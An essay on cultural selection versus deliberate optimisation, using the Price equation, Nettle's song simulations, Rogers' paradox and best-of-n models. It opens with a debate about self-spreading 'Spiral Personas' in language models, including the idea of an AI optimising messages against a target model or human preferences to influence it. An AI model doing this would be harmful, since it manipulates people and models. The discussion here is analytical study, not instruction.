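# Cultural Selection and Deliberate Optimisation: How Capabilities and Ideas Spread

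## The two models and the ground between them

Cultural evolution is the study of how learned things (skills, beliefs, recipes, institutions) change as people pass them to one another. Since the 1970s and 1980s, researchers have borrowed the mathematics of population genetics to describe this change. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) recounts that history. There are two competing explanations for how a technique or an idea improves and spreads. In deliberate optimisation, somebody predicts which action will produce the result and takes it. In cultural selection, many versions of a technique, belief, program or prompt, called variants, are in circulation, and people copy or keep some more than others. Most human culture mixes the two processes. The debate over how much each contributes has recently extended to AI systems, which can reason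 about what they write and can also copy text from one another in bulk.

### An exchange about personas

In February 2026 Raymond Douglas, a researcher at the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS), published the essay *Persona Parasitology*. He asked what the science of parasites would predict about "Spiral Personas", consistent characters that language models take on in conversation and that spread between users and models. Douglas argued that the parasite is the pattern of information that lives in models and people, and that the persona is closer to a symptom. He also listed ways the comparison might fail. For example, biological parasites do not strategise, whereas language models have something like reasoning.

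A commenter thought this point undermined much of what Douglas had predicted about personas. The commenter argued that parasite populations change almost purely through selection because they have no better mechanism. Ideas carried by AI can also be improved directly, without waiting for mutation and selection. A system can do this if it has a model of its target, such as a model of human preferences, or if it optimises against the language model it is meant to influence.

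Douglas replied that he saw no dichotomy between evolution and careful optimisation, and that a "weird middle area that's more like cultural selection" lies between them. He wrote that people mostly did not know why their food preparation tricks and social norms worked, yet the whole process was far more powerful than any individual brain. Similarly, he thought that individuals do have big ideas about religion and sometimes aim for growth, but that selection across semi-random mutations explains much more of how religions spread. He tentatively expected something comparable for AI, though he was "very unsure". One system's reasoning would cover only a small part of the search space, with worse feedback than mutation and selection together would have. Reasoning and selection would help each other, and selection would still do "a bunch of heavy lifting".

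The reply rests on two claims. The first is that a thousand people who each change something will try more variations than one reasoner can think through. The second is that a message that has already spread has been tested on real readers, whereas a planned message has been tested only against its author's idea of readers. The commenter's example of optimising directly against a target model bears on the second claim, because an AI that can query its target gets real feedback quickly and with little effort. But if it sends a thousand phrasings and keeps the one that works, it is running a small selection process of its own. Neither side offered measurements, and both argued from biology or human culture.

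### Selective and predictive optimisation

Douglas's *Optimisation* (May 2026) gives the distinction a general form. When something is very good at achieving an outcome, its behaviour may be guided by predictions about how to achieve that outcome, or some process may have selected the behaviour because it achieves the outcome. The predictive case includes things that make no predictions themselves but were crafted by something that does. Bacteria that develop resistance to antibiotics are at the selective end, and a hacker who finds a way into a secure system is at the predictive end. The predictive end is the same as deliberate optimisation, but the selective end is broader than cultural selection because it covers genes as well as learned behaviour.

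Douglas says that the binary is imperfect and lists some mixed cases without explaining them. One is dog breeding. A breeder predicts that puppies will take after their parents and pairs dogs accordingly, but does not design the differences between the puppies. Those arise by chance, and the breeder selects among them. Another is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It chooses each move by searching through possible continuations, using a neural network to decide which ones to examine. Training then adjusts the network to favour the moves that the search preferred and to predict the winner more accurately, so the next round of search starts from better estimates.

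Commenters added cases in which prediction sets up selection, or selection produces prediction. An art lover predicts that a contest will turn up good art, the contest selects among the entries, and the artists meanwhile predict what will win. One commenter guessed that selection produces a predicting agent when conditions vary so much from place to place that no fixed habit would work, as has happened in mammals. Another asked whether prediction is just internal selection, since a thinker considers several hypotheses and keeps the best. One answer was that a predictive optimiser has some part that holds beliefs about the external world, whatever its other parts do. By that test, an AI that ranks a thousand phrasings using its model of the reader is predicting, whereas sending all thousand and keeping the one that survives would be selection.

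Why does the difference matter? Douglas names three mistakes that people make when they take a partly selective process for a purely predictive one.

- They expect it to generalise too well. A predictor carries its goal into new circumstances, as far as its model of the world holds, while selected behaviour tends to go wrong outside the conditions that shaped it. Evolution gave people drives that once served reproduction. The same people now use contraceptives and eat enough ice cream to damage their hearts.
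- They see intent where there may be none. Political extremists, in Douglas's example, often notice correctly that things are suspiciously well set up to hurt them. They then overestimate how much anyone designed it, and may go looking for a group that could decide to stop.
- They underrate the search that has already taken place, because they can see no one doing any computation. Before scrapping a tradition that nobody can justify, Douglas advises, one should at least estimate how much optimisation has gone into it.

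The last piece of advice needs some care. A custom may be old because it beat many rivals or because nobody tried a rival, and its age alone doesn't show which. The opposite mistake is to treat a planner as a blind process and expect it to fail where it will adapt. The commenter in February in effect accused Douglas of this.

### Whether gradient descent is selection

Douglas put gradient descent in his selective column, and a commenter objected. Engineers train most neural networks by gradient descent, which calculates what small change to each adjustable number in the network would reduce the error, then makes all the changes at once. The commenter saw no pool of candidates in this, no acceptance or rejection, and no competition. As evidence that the difference matters, the commenter cited *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, in which Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies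 to fine-tune all the parameters of language models at the billion-parameter scale. These methods try random changes to the parameters, score the results and move towards the changes that scored well. Qiu and colleagues call the approach "fundamentally different" from the usual reinforcement learning, though they also advocate it.

One reply was that "with a squint" gradient descent and natural selection are the same, since both work locally, in a space of very many dimensions, with little or no foresight. The person who wrote it had earlier published a proof of a limited version. Let x be a genome made of continuous numbers, f(x) its fixed fitness score, and δ a tiny random mutation that is equally likely to point in any direction. The mutation changes the score by

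f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ δ · ∇f(x),

where ∇f(x), the gradient, points in the direction of steepest increase. Now let the chance that the mutant wins rise with this difference. Sideways mutations cancel out on average, and uphill ones win more often than downhill ones, so the average step points along the gradient.

The result depends on strong assumptions: a fitness function that never changes, vanishingly small mutations and, in its simplest version, a population of one or two with no mixing of lineages. A critic denied that it amounts to an equivalence. In practice, gradient descent estimates the slope from a small batch of training examples, so its errors in different parameters can be correlated, while the random mutations in the proof are uncorrelated. The proof's author conceded that the noise had not been shown to match but thought the detail unimportant. Another reply was that training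 selects among circuits already present in the network's random starting state. Someone answered that, as far as they knew, this was false.

The assumptions fail badly for culture. People combine recipes and doctrines freely, they make large changes as well as small ones, and the appeal of a variant often depends on what everybody else is doing. Gradient descent, like selection, does not look ahead, but training a single network involves no population of rivals that can copy one another. Findings about one process therefore do not transfer to the other without a separate argument.

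### Variation, selection and transmission

When a stew recipe passes between cooks, their versions differ, which is variation. Diners ask for some versions again and other cooks take those up more often, which is selection. Each cook who learns a version reproduces it closely enough for its differences to survive, which is transmission. The fitness of a version is the rate at which cooks copy or keep it, whether or not it does them any good. A popular, very salty stew has high fitness even if it shortens the lives of the people who eat it.

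A cook who misreads a teaspoon as a tablespoon produces a blind variation, one that arises without regard to whether it will work better. A cook who adds lemon to a flat stew because acid has rescued other dishes produces a guided variation. A directed change need not be an improvement. A cook raised on sweet food may add more sugar each time they pass on a recipe, without making it better. *Culture without copying or selection* calls directional change of this general kind "convergent transformation" and reserves "guided variation" for learning that raises fitness. In the broader usage, the cooks who add lemon and sugar are both guiding variation, because the way each thinks or learns gives the change its direction.

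Guided variation and selection can produce the same outcome in different ways. Acerbi and Mesoudi explain this using models that Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson built in the 1980s. Under guided variation, individuals alter what they learned in a common direction and pass it on without favouring any version, so the population converges without selection. Selection changes only how common each existing version is, so it depends on how much variety the population already has. Suppose that some of 100 cooks use lemon. Lemon could spread by selection if cooks copy a lemon version 1.2 times as often as a plain one. It could also spread by guided variation if cooks copy without preference but a tenth of the plain cooks work out for themselves that lemon helps.

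| Cooks using lemon at the start | After one round of selection | After one round of guided variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 10.9 |
| 50 | 54.5 | 55 |

Selection cannot spread the use of lemon until some cook has thought of it. When half the cooks use lemon, it is almost impossible to tell selection from deliberate optimisation by the totals, and an observer would have to watch individual cooks to know which was at work.

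Real cases fall along a continuum. Acerbi and Mesoudi treat baby naming as mostly selection, since parents choose from names already in use and pass the chosen one on intact. Storytellers do not retell Cinderella word for word, and the pumpkin coach survives because each teller is likely to rebuild it. In *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, Mesoudi (2020) describes two research traditions that study the two dynamics, one that grew out of population genetics and one that draws more on cognitive science. *Blind and Incremental or Directed and Disruptive* (2021) rejects both the extreme position that intentional creation refutes cultural evolution and the opposite extreme that cultural variation is blind and selection is the only directional force.

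Even the classification of a change can depend on the unit one counts. In *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, Morin discusses his own study of portraits, in which sitters came to look directly at the viewer. If the unit is the portrait, painters were selectively copying the successful ones, but if it is the painter, each may have adopted an elder's style and pushed the direct gaze a little further. Morin grants that this should make researchers hesitate.

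### Darwin's unconscious selection

Charles Darwin described a middle case in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). He wrote that eminent breeders select methodically to make a new strain, but he thought another kind of selection, which he called unconscious, was more important for his purpose. A man who keeps pointers tries to get good dogs and breeds from his best ones, with no wish or expectation of permanently altering the breed. Darwin thought this practice would still alter the breed if it continued for centuries.

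Darwin relied partly on inference to argue that the process would modify a breed. In the 1859 and 1860 editions he wrote that he "cannot doubt" it, which he changed in 1861 to "we may infer". He noted that nobody could recognise such slow changes without old measurements or careful drawings for comparison. His example was the King Charles's spaniel, which he saw reason to believe had changed a good deal since that king's time. The livestock breeders Bakewell and Collins, he wrote, greatly modified their cattle within their own lifetimes by using the very same process more methodically.

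The owner of the pointers and Douglas's religious founders both combine planning with selection, but they plan at different stages. The owner judges his dogs and deliberately chooses the parents of the next litter, but he doesn't foresee the effect on the breed, and he doesn't control which differences appear among the puppies. The founders are in nearly the reverse position. They may design a doctrine with great care, but they have little say over which doctrines are still around in three hundred years.

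### Three questions

It helps, then, to ask separately who produces the variants, what decides which of them survive, and whether anyone understands why they work.

| Case | Who or what produces the variants | What decides which survive | Who understands why they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic resistance | Chance changes in genes | The drug | No bacterium |
| Darwin's pointers | Chance differences between puppies | Owners who breed from their best dogs | Owners know a good dog when they see one, and little about heredity |
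| Customary food preparation | Cooks, by accident and by tinkering | Which cooks others copy | Mostly nobody, on Douglas's account |
| An art contest | Artists who try to guess what will win | The judges | Possibly the artists, in part |
| Breaking into a secure system | The hacker | The hacker's judgement, then the system itself | The hacker |

On the first question, Muthukrishna and Henrich argue in *INNOVATION IN THE COLLECTIVE BRAIN* that innovation comes mainly from serendipity, recombination and incremental improvement, rather than from a talented few. These sources range from pure accident to steady effort. The second question concerns the evaluator, which scores the variants and so determines which are kept. It may be a market, a judge or a test program. An evaluator can be entirely mechanical even when the people who supply the variants plan every detail.

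The third question is about causal understanding, meaning knowledge of which features make a thing work. It can be tested by asking someone to predict the effect of a change. This understanding varies independently of the other two factors. The cook who added lemon to the stew used experience of past dishes to guide variation, but may not have known why acid helps. A food chemist could explain exactly why it helps and still see the neighbours copy the salty version. Douglas's short reply makes an independent claim about each question: mutation is "semi-random", selection accounts for much of the result, and people did not know why their customs helped.

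## How to measure what selection contributes

If we know which cook learned from which, we can separate selection from guided variation even when the totals look the same. The population geneticist George Price published an equation for doing this in 1970. Price thought his mathematics would apply to any kind of selection, including in nature and in markets.

### The Price equation

Suppose that some workshops make the same kind of tool and that each of their successors learns from one of them. The average quality of the tools then changes by

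Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

- z is the trait of interest, here the score of a workshop's tool. The bar marks an average, so Δz̄ is the change in the average score between the original workshops and their successors.
- w is a workshop's fitness, the number of successors who copy it, and w̄ is the average fitness.
- Δz, without the bar, is the average score of a workshop's successors minus its own score.
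- E is an average over the original workshops.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and score, the average of (w − w̄)(z − z̄). It is positive when better tools attract more copiers.

The covariance part is the selection term, which gives the change that would occur if every successor copied perfectly. The other part is the transmission term, the average change between model and copy, weighted towards workshops with more copiers. Guided variation appears in this term.

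Suppose four workshops have tools that score 1, 2, 3 and 4. The workshops attract 0, 1, 1 and 2 successors respectively, and each successor thinks of a modification that adds 0.25 to the tool's score.

| Score z | Successors w | (w − w̄)(z − z̄) | wΔz | Successors' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.25, 4.25 |
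| Average: 2.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.5 |

The average score rises from 2.5 to 3.5. Selection contributes 0.75 of that gain and thought contributes 0.25.

These figures describe a single round. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) calls the equation a tautology, since it is true of any data and cannot predict the next generation. He still thinks it useful, because the total change does not show how much came from selection and how much from thought. The covariance equals the variance of the scores multiplied by a slope, the number of extra successors that each extra point attracts. In the example the variance is 1.25 and the slope is 0.6. The variance of the successors' scores is smaller, at about 0.69. If the slope stays the same and thought again adds 0.25, selection will contribute only 0.41 in the next round. Its share will fall from 75% to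 62% even though people choose and think as they did before.

### What the 75% leaves out

The table doesn't show why two successors copied the best workshop. They may have tested all four tools and understood why one cut better, or the workshop may have stood beside the main road. The selection term is 0.75 in both cases. Price intended selection to be this broad. Lewens (2024) recounts in *Cultural selection* that Price's examples included a shopper picking apples and Musorgsky, who based *Pictures at an Exhibition* on 11 of the 400 works in a friend's memorial show. Musorgsky's choice was not blind, so the selection term can be large even when the people who choose do a great deal of deliberate optimisation.

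Reasoning may also have produced the tools in the first place. With the same pattern of copying, selection would have contributed nothing if all four had scored 2.5, and 0.375 if they had scored 1.75, 2.25, 2.75 and 3.25. If the maker of the best tool spent years working out its design, that effort is part of the starting conditions, and the equation covers only what happened afterwards. The effect of that effort would have appeared in the transmission term in an analysis of the earlier round.

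The 0.25 is uncertain for a different reason. It is a net figure, so successors might have lost 0.5 through careless copying and gained 0.75 through thought. Thought would then have contributed as much as selection.

The split also depends on what the analyst counts, as it did with Morin's portraits. Suppose each successor found the improvement by making several slightly different prototypes and keeping the best. An analyst who counts workshops will record the 0.25 as transmission, while one who counts prototypes will record it as selection, which brings selection's share of the gain to 100%.

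All of these calculations require knowing who copied whom. Lewens imagines two inventors. Shy Simon builds an excellent gadget that nobody notices, while Outgoing Oswald shows everybody a poor one. People look at Oswald's gadget, think they can do better, and build something just like Simon's. If Simon's gadget scores 10, Oswald's scores 2, and two people learn from Oswald, the average rises from 6 to 10. The equation divides this gain of 4 into −4 from selection and +8 from transmission. The arithmetic is correct, but it implies strong selection for a gadget that impressed no one. Lewens objects that calling Oswald highly fit exaggerates his part in the result. One could instead define a cultural parent as someone whose trait influenced the learner's, but then the number of offspring and their resemblance to the parent are no longer separate facts, which Price's method requires them to be.

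Real influence can be even harder to trace. Nettle describes two colleagues who pass a theory back and forth, each correcting the other, until neither colleague's view is the ancestor of the other's. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* summarises the doubts of the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who points out that people in many societies learn from several members of their community and from the environment, so a trait often has no clear parent. Even when the parent is clear, fitness can depend on when one measures it. Nettle's example is a populist policy that appeals to people on first hearing but fails under sustained argument. Its fitness is high if one counts converts in the first week, but may be low if one counts those who still believe in it after a debate.

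### Nettle's case for transmission

When a swimming animal evolves a streamlined body, biologists infer that selection produced it. Nettle argues that this inference works for genes because their transmission term is usually close to zero. Cells copy DNA faithfully, a parent's two versions of a gene have equal chances of being passed on, and mutations arise regardless of whether they improve function. But people who learn a song or a story forget parts, fill the gaps with something familiar and adapt the rest to their own purposes, and these changes tend to go in consistent directions.

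He illustrated the problem with three simulations, each of 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Every singer learned from five members of the previous generation. The trait was the entropy of a singer's style, meaning how hard it is to guess the next note. Low-entropy songs are repetitive and easy to learn.

| What attracted learners | What learners did to the songs | Selection term | Transmission term |
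|---|---|---|---|
| Easy songs | Copied them without bias | Towards easier songs | About zero |
| Nothing in particular | Simplified them slightly | About zero | Towards easier songs |
| Difficult songs, which carried prestige | Simplified them more strongly | Towards harder songs | Towards easier songs |

The average entropy fell along nearly the same curve in all three simulations. A researcher who saw only the curve might conclude that selection had favoured easy songs, even where it had worked against them throughout. Nettle chose the strengths of these forces himself, so the simulations show that this mistake is possible, but not how common it is.

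Some experiments with real people isolate either selection or transmission. MacCallum and colleagues had the public choose among computer-generated tunes, which allowed selection but no biased copying by people. Ravignani and Delgado had people pass on music with no selection. In both experiments the music moved towards features common in human musical traditions. Eriksson and Coultas measured both forces in the spread of urban legends. Participants preferred to read the more disgusting stories (selection) and made stories more disgusting when they retold them (transmission).

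Nettle gives most weight to transmission chains, in which each participant inherits the previous participant's version and passes on their own. Because each participant has exactly one successor, everyone has the same fitness, so the covariance is zero and any consistent change must come from transmission. Such chains have produced regular grammar, musical rhythms and verse metres within a few generations. Nettle argues that if so much order appears without selection, design-like properties of culture "may owe more to transmission biases than to cultural selection".

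He is right to hedge, because a chain that excludes selection shows only what transmission can do alone, not how much selection would have added. Acerbi and Mesoudi had already noted that experimenters rarely build selection into transmission chains, so the amount of evidence for transmission partly reflects which experiments people have chosen to run. Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012), in *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, made the opposite criticism of the design used by MacCallum and colleagues, which they said emphasised selection at the expense of other basic features of culture.

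A selectionist can also question how far the examples generalise. A grammar or a rhythm is well designed largely because it is easy to learn, so learners who simplify it improve it in that respect without trying. A boat must float as well as be easy to remember, and learners who simplify its construction may well make it worse, so somebody has to notice which boats sink. Houkes (2012), in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, defends a place for selection in explaining this kind of cumulative improvement. Dual-inheritance theory, the tradition of Boyd and Richerson, treats genes and culture as two linked systems of inheritance. Houkes reads it as involving two selection processes, one acting on people's inherited ways of learning and the other on the cultural items they learn. He adds that the second needs more modelling, so his argument supports a role for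 selection but does not measure how large it is.

### Subjective selection

Whether people notice which boats sink depends on what they are able to judge. Singh (2022), in *Subjective selection and the evolution of complex culture*, argues that people adopt and pass on the variants that seem to best satisfy their goals, so culture comes to seem more and more effective. The result may be effective, as a spear is, or may only look that way. Singh, Acerbi and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond social learning*, give the example of baseball scouts who judged players on traits that were easy to see and undervalued others, which made teams systematically inefficient. They explain magic in a similar way. People readily believe that acting on a doll will affect the rival it resembles, so the practice survives even though it does nothing to the rival.

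In Price's terms, such people produce differences in fitness, but fitness follows apparent quality. Suppose the two middling workshops make the handsomest tools and attract two copiers each, while the best and worst attract none. Copying is then highly selective, but the covariance between fitness and true quality is zero, so selection does not improve how well the tools work. Subjective selection can also affect the transmission term, because people who want a tool to look effective will alter it as they copy it.

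Most selectionists can accept that people choose in this way, since it is selection with a human evaluator, but they dispute whether the user's own judgement of a practice matters most. Singh and colleagues review models in which people copy those who are healthy, successful or prestigious. A learner who copies a successful hunter's whole routine may pick up a useful habit without ever judging that habit. Groups with better customs may also outlast others, whatever their members think the customs are for.

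The two accounts make different predictions about a useful practice whose benefit nobody can perceive. If people keep only what seems to serve them, the practice should last only when it appeals to them for another reason. Under success-based copying, it could spread anyway. Singh can more easily explain the survival of a practice that is wasteful but appealing. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* reports a laboratory example, in which visual similarity was enough to keep people using wasteful solutions that did not work. The paper says that the experiment tested only one kind of appeal, and that the practice was much simpler than divination or shamanism. It also points out that most experiments on cultural improvement give participants immediate and accurate payoffs, which many real interventions do not provide. Laboratory results may therefore overstate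 how much selection improves things in ordinary life.

### Cultural attraction

Some researchers, many of them following the anthropologist Dan Sperber, doubt that copying is the right starting point. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) argue that if people copied everything faithfully, they would copy occasional errors too, and if errors were frequent, little would stay stable. Stability could come from learners averaging what several people do, or all copying the same few people. It could also come from their minds transforming different inputs in similar ways, so that the outputs converge on particular forms, called attractors. For example, children hear the word "red" applied to many shades. Speakers share a sense of what a typical red looks like, even though they don't adopt the first shade they heard as the standard or average all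 the samples.

Attraction belongs in Price's transmission term, but because that term is an average, it can be near zero even when attraction is strong. Suppose people find a 30-centimetre handle natural, so they shorten longer handles and lengthen shorter ones when they copy them. If a population's handles average 40 centimetres, the transmission term will be negative. Once the average reaches 30, the term will be about zero, although learners still correct every unusual handle they copy, which keeps the tradition stable.

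Acerbi and Mesoudi reply that cultural evolution researchers never ignored transformation and often use transmission chains to study it. They also deny that attraction must come from universal features of the mind. In an experiment by Mesoudi and O'Brien, participants improved a design by trial and error, and because the task had several good solutions, different people settled on different ones. Individual modification can therefore maintain diversity as well as produce uniformity.

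Selectionists also separate the two forces because each produces a different pattern over time. In *Model 3* of Mesoudi's modelling tutorial, selection depends on existing variety, so a favoured variant spreads along an S-shaped curve. Individuals switching to it on their own would not produce that curve. Many real innovations spread along S-shaped curves. But Houkes describes an older marketing model that generates the same shape without any differences in fitness, from innovators who adopt a product early and imitators who follow. He reports that several rival models fit S-shaped data so similarly that the available records can't distinguish between them. The curve is therefore weak evidence for selection unless somebody has also recorded how individuals made their choices.

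Lewens sees no need to choose between attraction and selection. He compares culture with animal development, in which a body's organisation makes some variations easier to produce than others, and natural selection then acts on the variations that appear. Attraction can likewise influence which versions of a recipe people come up with, while selection affects which of them last. This seems right as a description. It also means that the two contributions may not be separable quantities, because how much selection can achieve depends on the variants people come up with.

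### Removing one part at a time

Another way to measure a factor's contribution is to remove the factor and see how much of the result disappears. Engineers call this an ablation when they remove part of a system to measure the loss in performance. The method compares what happened with what would have happened without the factor, whereas the Price equation divides up only what did happen.

In the workshop example, suppose instead that all four workshops began with the same tool, scoring 2.5. Their owners then thought hard about new designs. Some ideas worked and others failed, which produced the tools scoring 1, 2, 3 and 4. Successors copied these tools in the same pattern as before and added 0.25 through further thought, so the average again rose from 2.5 to 3.5. We can remove selection from this example by giving every workshop one successor, or remove reasoning by letting nobody invent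 or improve anything.

| | Equal copying | Better tools attract more copiers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reasons | Gain of 0 | Gain of 0 |
| Owners and successors reason | Gain of 0.25 | Gain of 1 |

Without selection, the gain falls from 1 to 0.25, a loss of 0.75. Without reasoning, the whole gain of 1 disappears, because selection has no effect when all the tools are identical. The two losses add up to 1.75, which is more than the total gain, because 0.75 of the gain needs both selection and reasoning and is counted in both losses. Adding the losses or reading them as shares of the gain therefore makes no sense.

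One can force them into shares by introducing the two parts in each possible order and averaging what each adds, a method game theorists call the Shapley value. In this example, the shares are 0.625 for reasoning and 0.375 for selection. The Price equation, applied to the final round of copying, gave 0.25 for reasoning and 0.75 for selection. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but they count different things. The Price equation counts the whole effect of uneven copying on the existing tools as selection, while the Shapley value counts half of the joint gain as reasoning's contribution because reasoning made the tools different.

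The losses from removing each part alone can also add up to less than the loss from removing both. Suppose a tool has one flaw, which a careful maker would see and selection would eliminate even if nobody did. Removing either safeguard alone does no harm, but removing both leaves the flaw in place. An experimenter who ran only the two single removals would wrongly conclude that neither safeguard mattered. All four combinations in the table are needed to tell whether the parts depend on each other or duplicate each other.

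The result also depends on what replaces the missing part. In the table, removing reasoning left the workshops with identical tools. But accidents and idle tinkering might have produced the same spread from 1 to 4, and selection alone would then have achieved a gain of 0.75. The loss from removing reasoning would be only 0.25, and the two losses would add up to 1. So a claim about how much reasoning contributes depends on an assumption about how good the blind variation would have been without it. Douglas and his commenter disagreed about this when they argued over how much of the search one reasoner could cover.

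Removing selection also requires deciding what to replace it with. The usual replacement is a neutral condition, in which people or programs still vary and copy things but success has no effect on what they copy. Experimenters can arrange this with populations of language-model agents. They can also limit reasoning by asking people to improve designs without giving them the means to work out why the designs succeed. Nobody can rerun the history of a religion or a cuisine without its founders' plans or its rivals, so estimates for such cases have to come from models or from comparisons with similar traditions that lacked one or the other.

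## Formal models of when selection outdoes good reasoning

The simplest model compares one well-reasoned attempt at making a tool with the best of many blind ones. Suppose tool quality, measured in standard deviations above the average blind attempt, follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). About one blind attempt in six then scores above 1. Good reasoning shifts the whole distribution up by 1. Blind attempts still average 0, but somebody tests all the resulting tools and keeps the best.

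In *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) approximate the expected quality of the best of n blind attempts as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. The expected values are about 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24 for 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. The best of just four blind attempts has an expected quality of 1.03, slightly better than one reasoned attempt. If the reasoner makes all the attempts and keeps the best, the gain from reasoning adds to the gain from selection.

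| Attempts | Gain from selection | Gain from reasoning | Total | Selection's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1 | 2.54 | 61% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1 | 3.51 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1 | 4.24 | 76% |

The shares are easy to calculate here because reasoning raises the average without changing the spread, but they still depend on how good the reasoner is. A reasoner who raises the average by 3 would cut selection's share at 100 attempts from 71% to 46%.

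Reasoning may also reduce the spread in quality, since makers who have learned the same theory tend to build similar tools. If it halves the standard deviation, the best of 100 reasoned attempts has an expected quality of 1 + 1.25 = 2.25, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100 blind ones. If quality instead follows an exponential distribution, with many mediocre variants and a few excellent ones, the best of 100 is expected to be 4.19 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.51 under a normal distribution.

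### What selection needs

So far the evaluator has always known which tool was best. Suppose instead that its scores have a correlation of only 0.3 with true quality. The top scorer out of 100 still scores 2.51 standard deviations above average, but its expected quality is only 0.3 × 2.51, or about 0.75, standard deviations above average. A single reasoned attempt does better, and selection would need about 1,400 attempts to match it. With 100 attempts, selection beats reasoning only if the correlation is above about 0.4.

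Each trial must also use few resources. Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds 0.97 standard deviations of quality, about 0.011 per extra attempt, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73, or about 0.0008 each. If a trial uses resources worth 0.005 standard deviations of quality, only the first expansion is worthwhile. Time also limits the number of trials. A hundred workshops can test a hundred designs in a year, but one workshop testing a design a year would need a century.

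Finally, other people have to copy the winner faithfully. If each copy keeps 80% of the original's lead over the average, a lead of 2.51 shrinks to 0.82 after five rounds of copying. A reasoned design's lead would shrink at the same rate, unless the people copying it understand it well enough to correct the errors.

### Rogers' paradox

Even perfect copying may not benefit a population if its members copy indiscriminately. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed this with an imaginary species, the snerdwump, which lives in a changing environment. Some snerdwumps learn individually and always find the behaviour that suits current conditions, but the effort of learning lowers their fitness. Others copy a random member of the previous generation.

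Let b be the benefit of behaving correctly, c the fraction of it that individual learning uses up, u the chance in each generation of a disturbance that makes old information worthless, and p the proportion of snerdwumps that copy. If copying is free, the two types gain the following amounts compared with an animal that guesses:

- individual learners: b(1 − c)
- copiers: b(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u)).

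Every copied behaviour goes back, through some number of copiers, to an individual who learned it from the environment. The more copiers there are, the longer that chain tends to be and the more likely it is that a disturbance has occurred since. With b = 1, c = 0.5 and u = 0.1, the formulas give these results:

| Proportion who copy | Copier's gain | Individual learner's gain | Population average |
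|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Eight in nine | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The population's average gain is highest at an intermediate share of copiers. But Rogers assumed that natural selection spreads whichever way of learning brings more reproductive success, and at the halfway point that is still copying. Copiers therefore keep increasing until they do no better than individual learners, whose gain stays at 0.50 throughout. The average is then also 0.50, the same as before anyone copied. Later researchers named this Rogers' paradox because culture seems so obviously to have benefited humans.

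Rogers noted that in his model successful individuals are no more likely than others to be copied, learners do not prefer useful behaviours, nobody improves what they copy, and nobody considers the quality of the available information before deciding how to learn. Natural selection acts on the ways of learning, but cultural selection does not act on the behaviours. The paradox therefore shows that low-effort copying cannot replace selection or thought, but it is not evidence that cultural selection is weak.

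Copying selectively can remove the paradox. A "critical social learner" copies first and learns alone only if the copied behaviour turns out badly. A "conditional social learner" learns alone first and copies only if that fails. *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved* (Rendell, Fogarty and Laland, 2009) tested both strategies on a simulated grid of 6,400 individuals. In some simulations copiers could learn only from their neighbours, and in others from anyone on the grid. Both strategies could raise average success above that of a population of individual learners.

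The grid also produced a worse version of the paradox, in which indiscriminate copiers could spread when copying was local, even while they lowered average fitness below what individual learners would have achieved alone. Under some conditions they also outcompeted both of the more careful strategies. The careful strategies depend on feedback, because Rendell and colleagues assumed that individuals can tell when a behaviour does not fit the environment, even if they do not know which behaviour would.

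Other changes to the model help less. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* adds age groups to the population and finds that the paradox remains. It cites the general condition that culture raises a population's success only if it makes individual learning more accurate or less burdensome. *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning* lets people prefer to learn from others who resemble them. This makes the circulating information more accurate, up to a limit that depends on how well visible similarity predicts correct behaviour. The limit resembles the one that a weakly correlated evaluator placed on the best of 100 tools.

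### Copying from an AI system

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulated 1,000 people who could learn alone, copy one another, or copy an AI that had learned from all of them. The AI took no effort to use, and its knowledge matched the population average at each step. In the long run, the population understood the world no better or worse than it did without the AI. Making the AI easier to use or more reliable, relative to copying people, did not improve that understanding either.

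The simulation then compared two kinds of caution. In the first, the AI became unavailable whenever people could expect to do better alone. They used it much less, but collective understanding stayed the same. In the second, people checked the AI's answer and worked the problem out themselves if it was wrong. This raised collective understanding, but by less when the world changed quickly.

Collins and colleagues model this checking with the formula 1 − (1 − pₛ)(1 − pᵢ), where pₛ is the chance that the copied answer is right and pᵢ is the chance that a person working alone gets it right. If both are 60%, the checker succeeds 84% of the time. The formula counts a success whenever either answer is right. This holds only if people always recognise a wrong answer from the AI, so the formula overstates the gain for anyone who accepts plausible mistakes.

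An AI that learned directly from the world instead of from people could also improve collective understanding if its learning took few resources and usually succeeded. If it often reached wrong conclusions, collective understanding fell unless people were already checking. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) describes a related simulation with several AI systems, in which directing each learner to a suitable source also resolved the paradox. All these remedies bring back some form of discrimination, by judging either the answer or the source.

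### Intelligent individuals who rarely think

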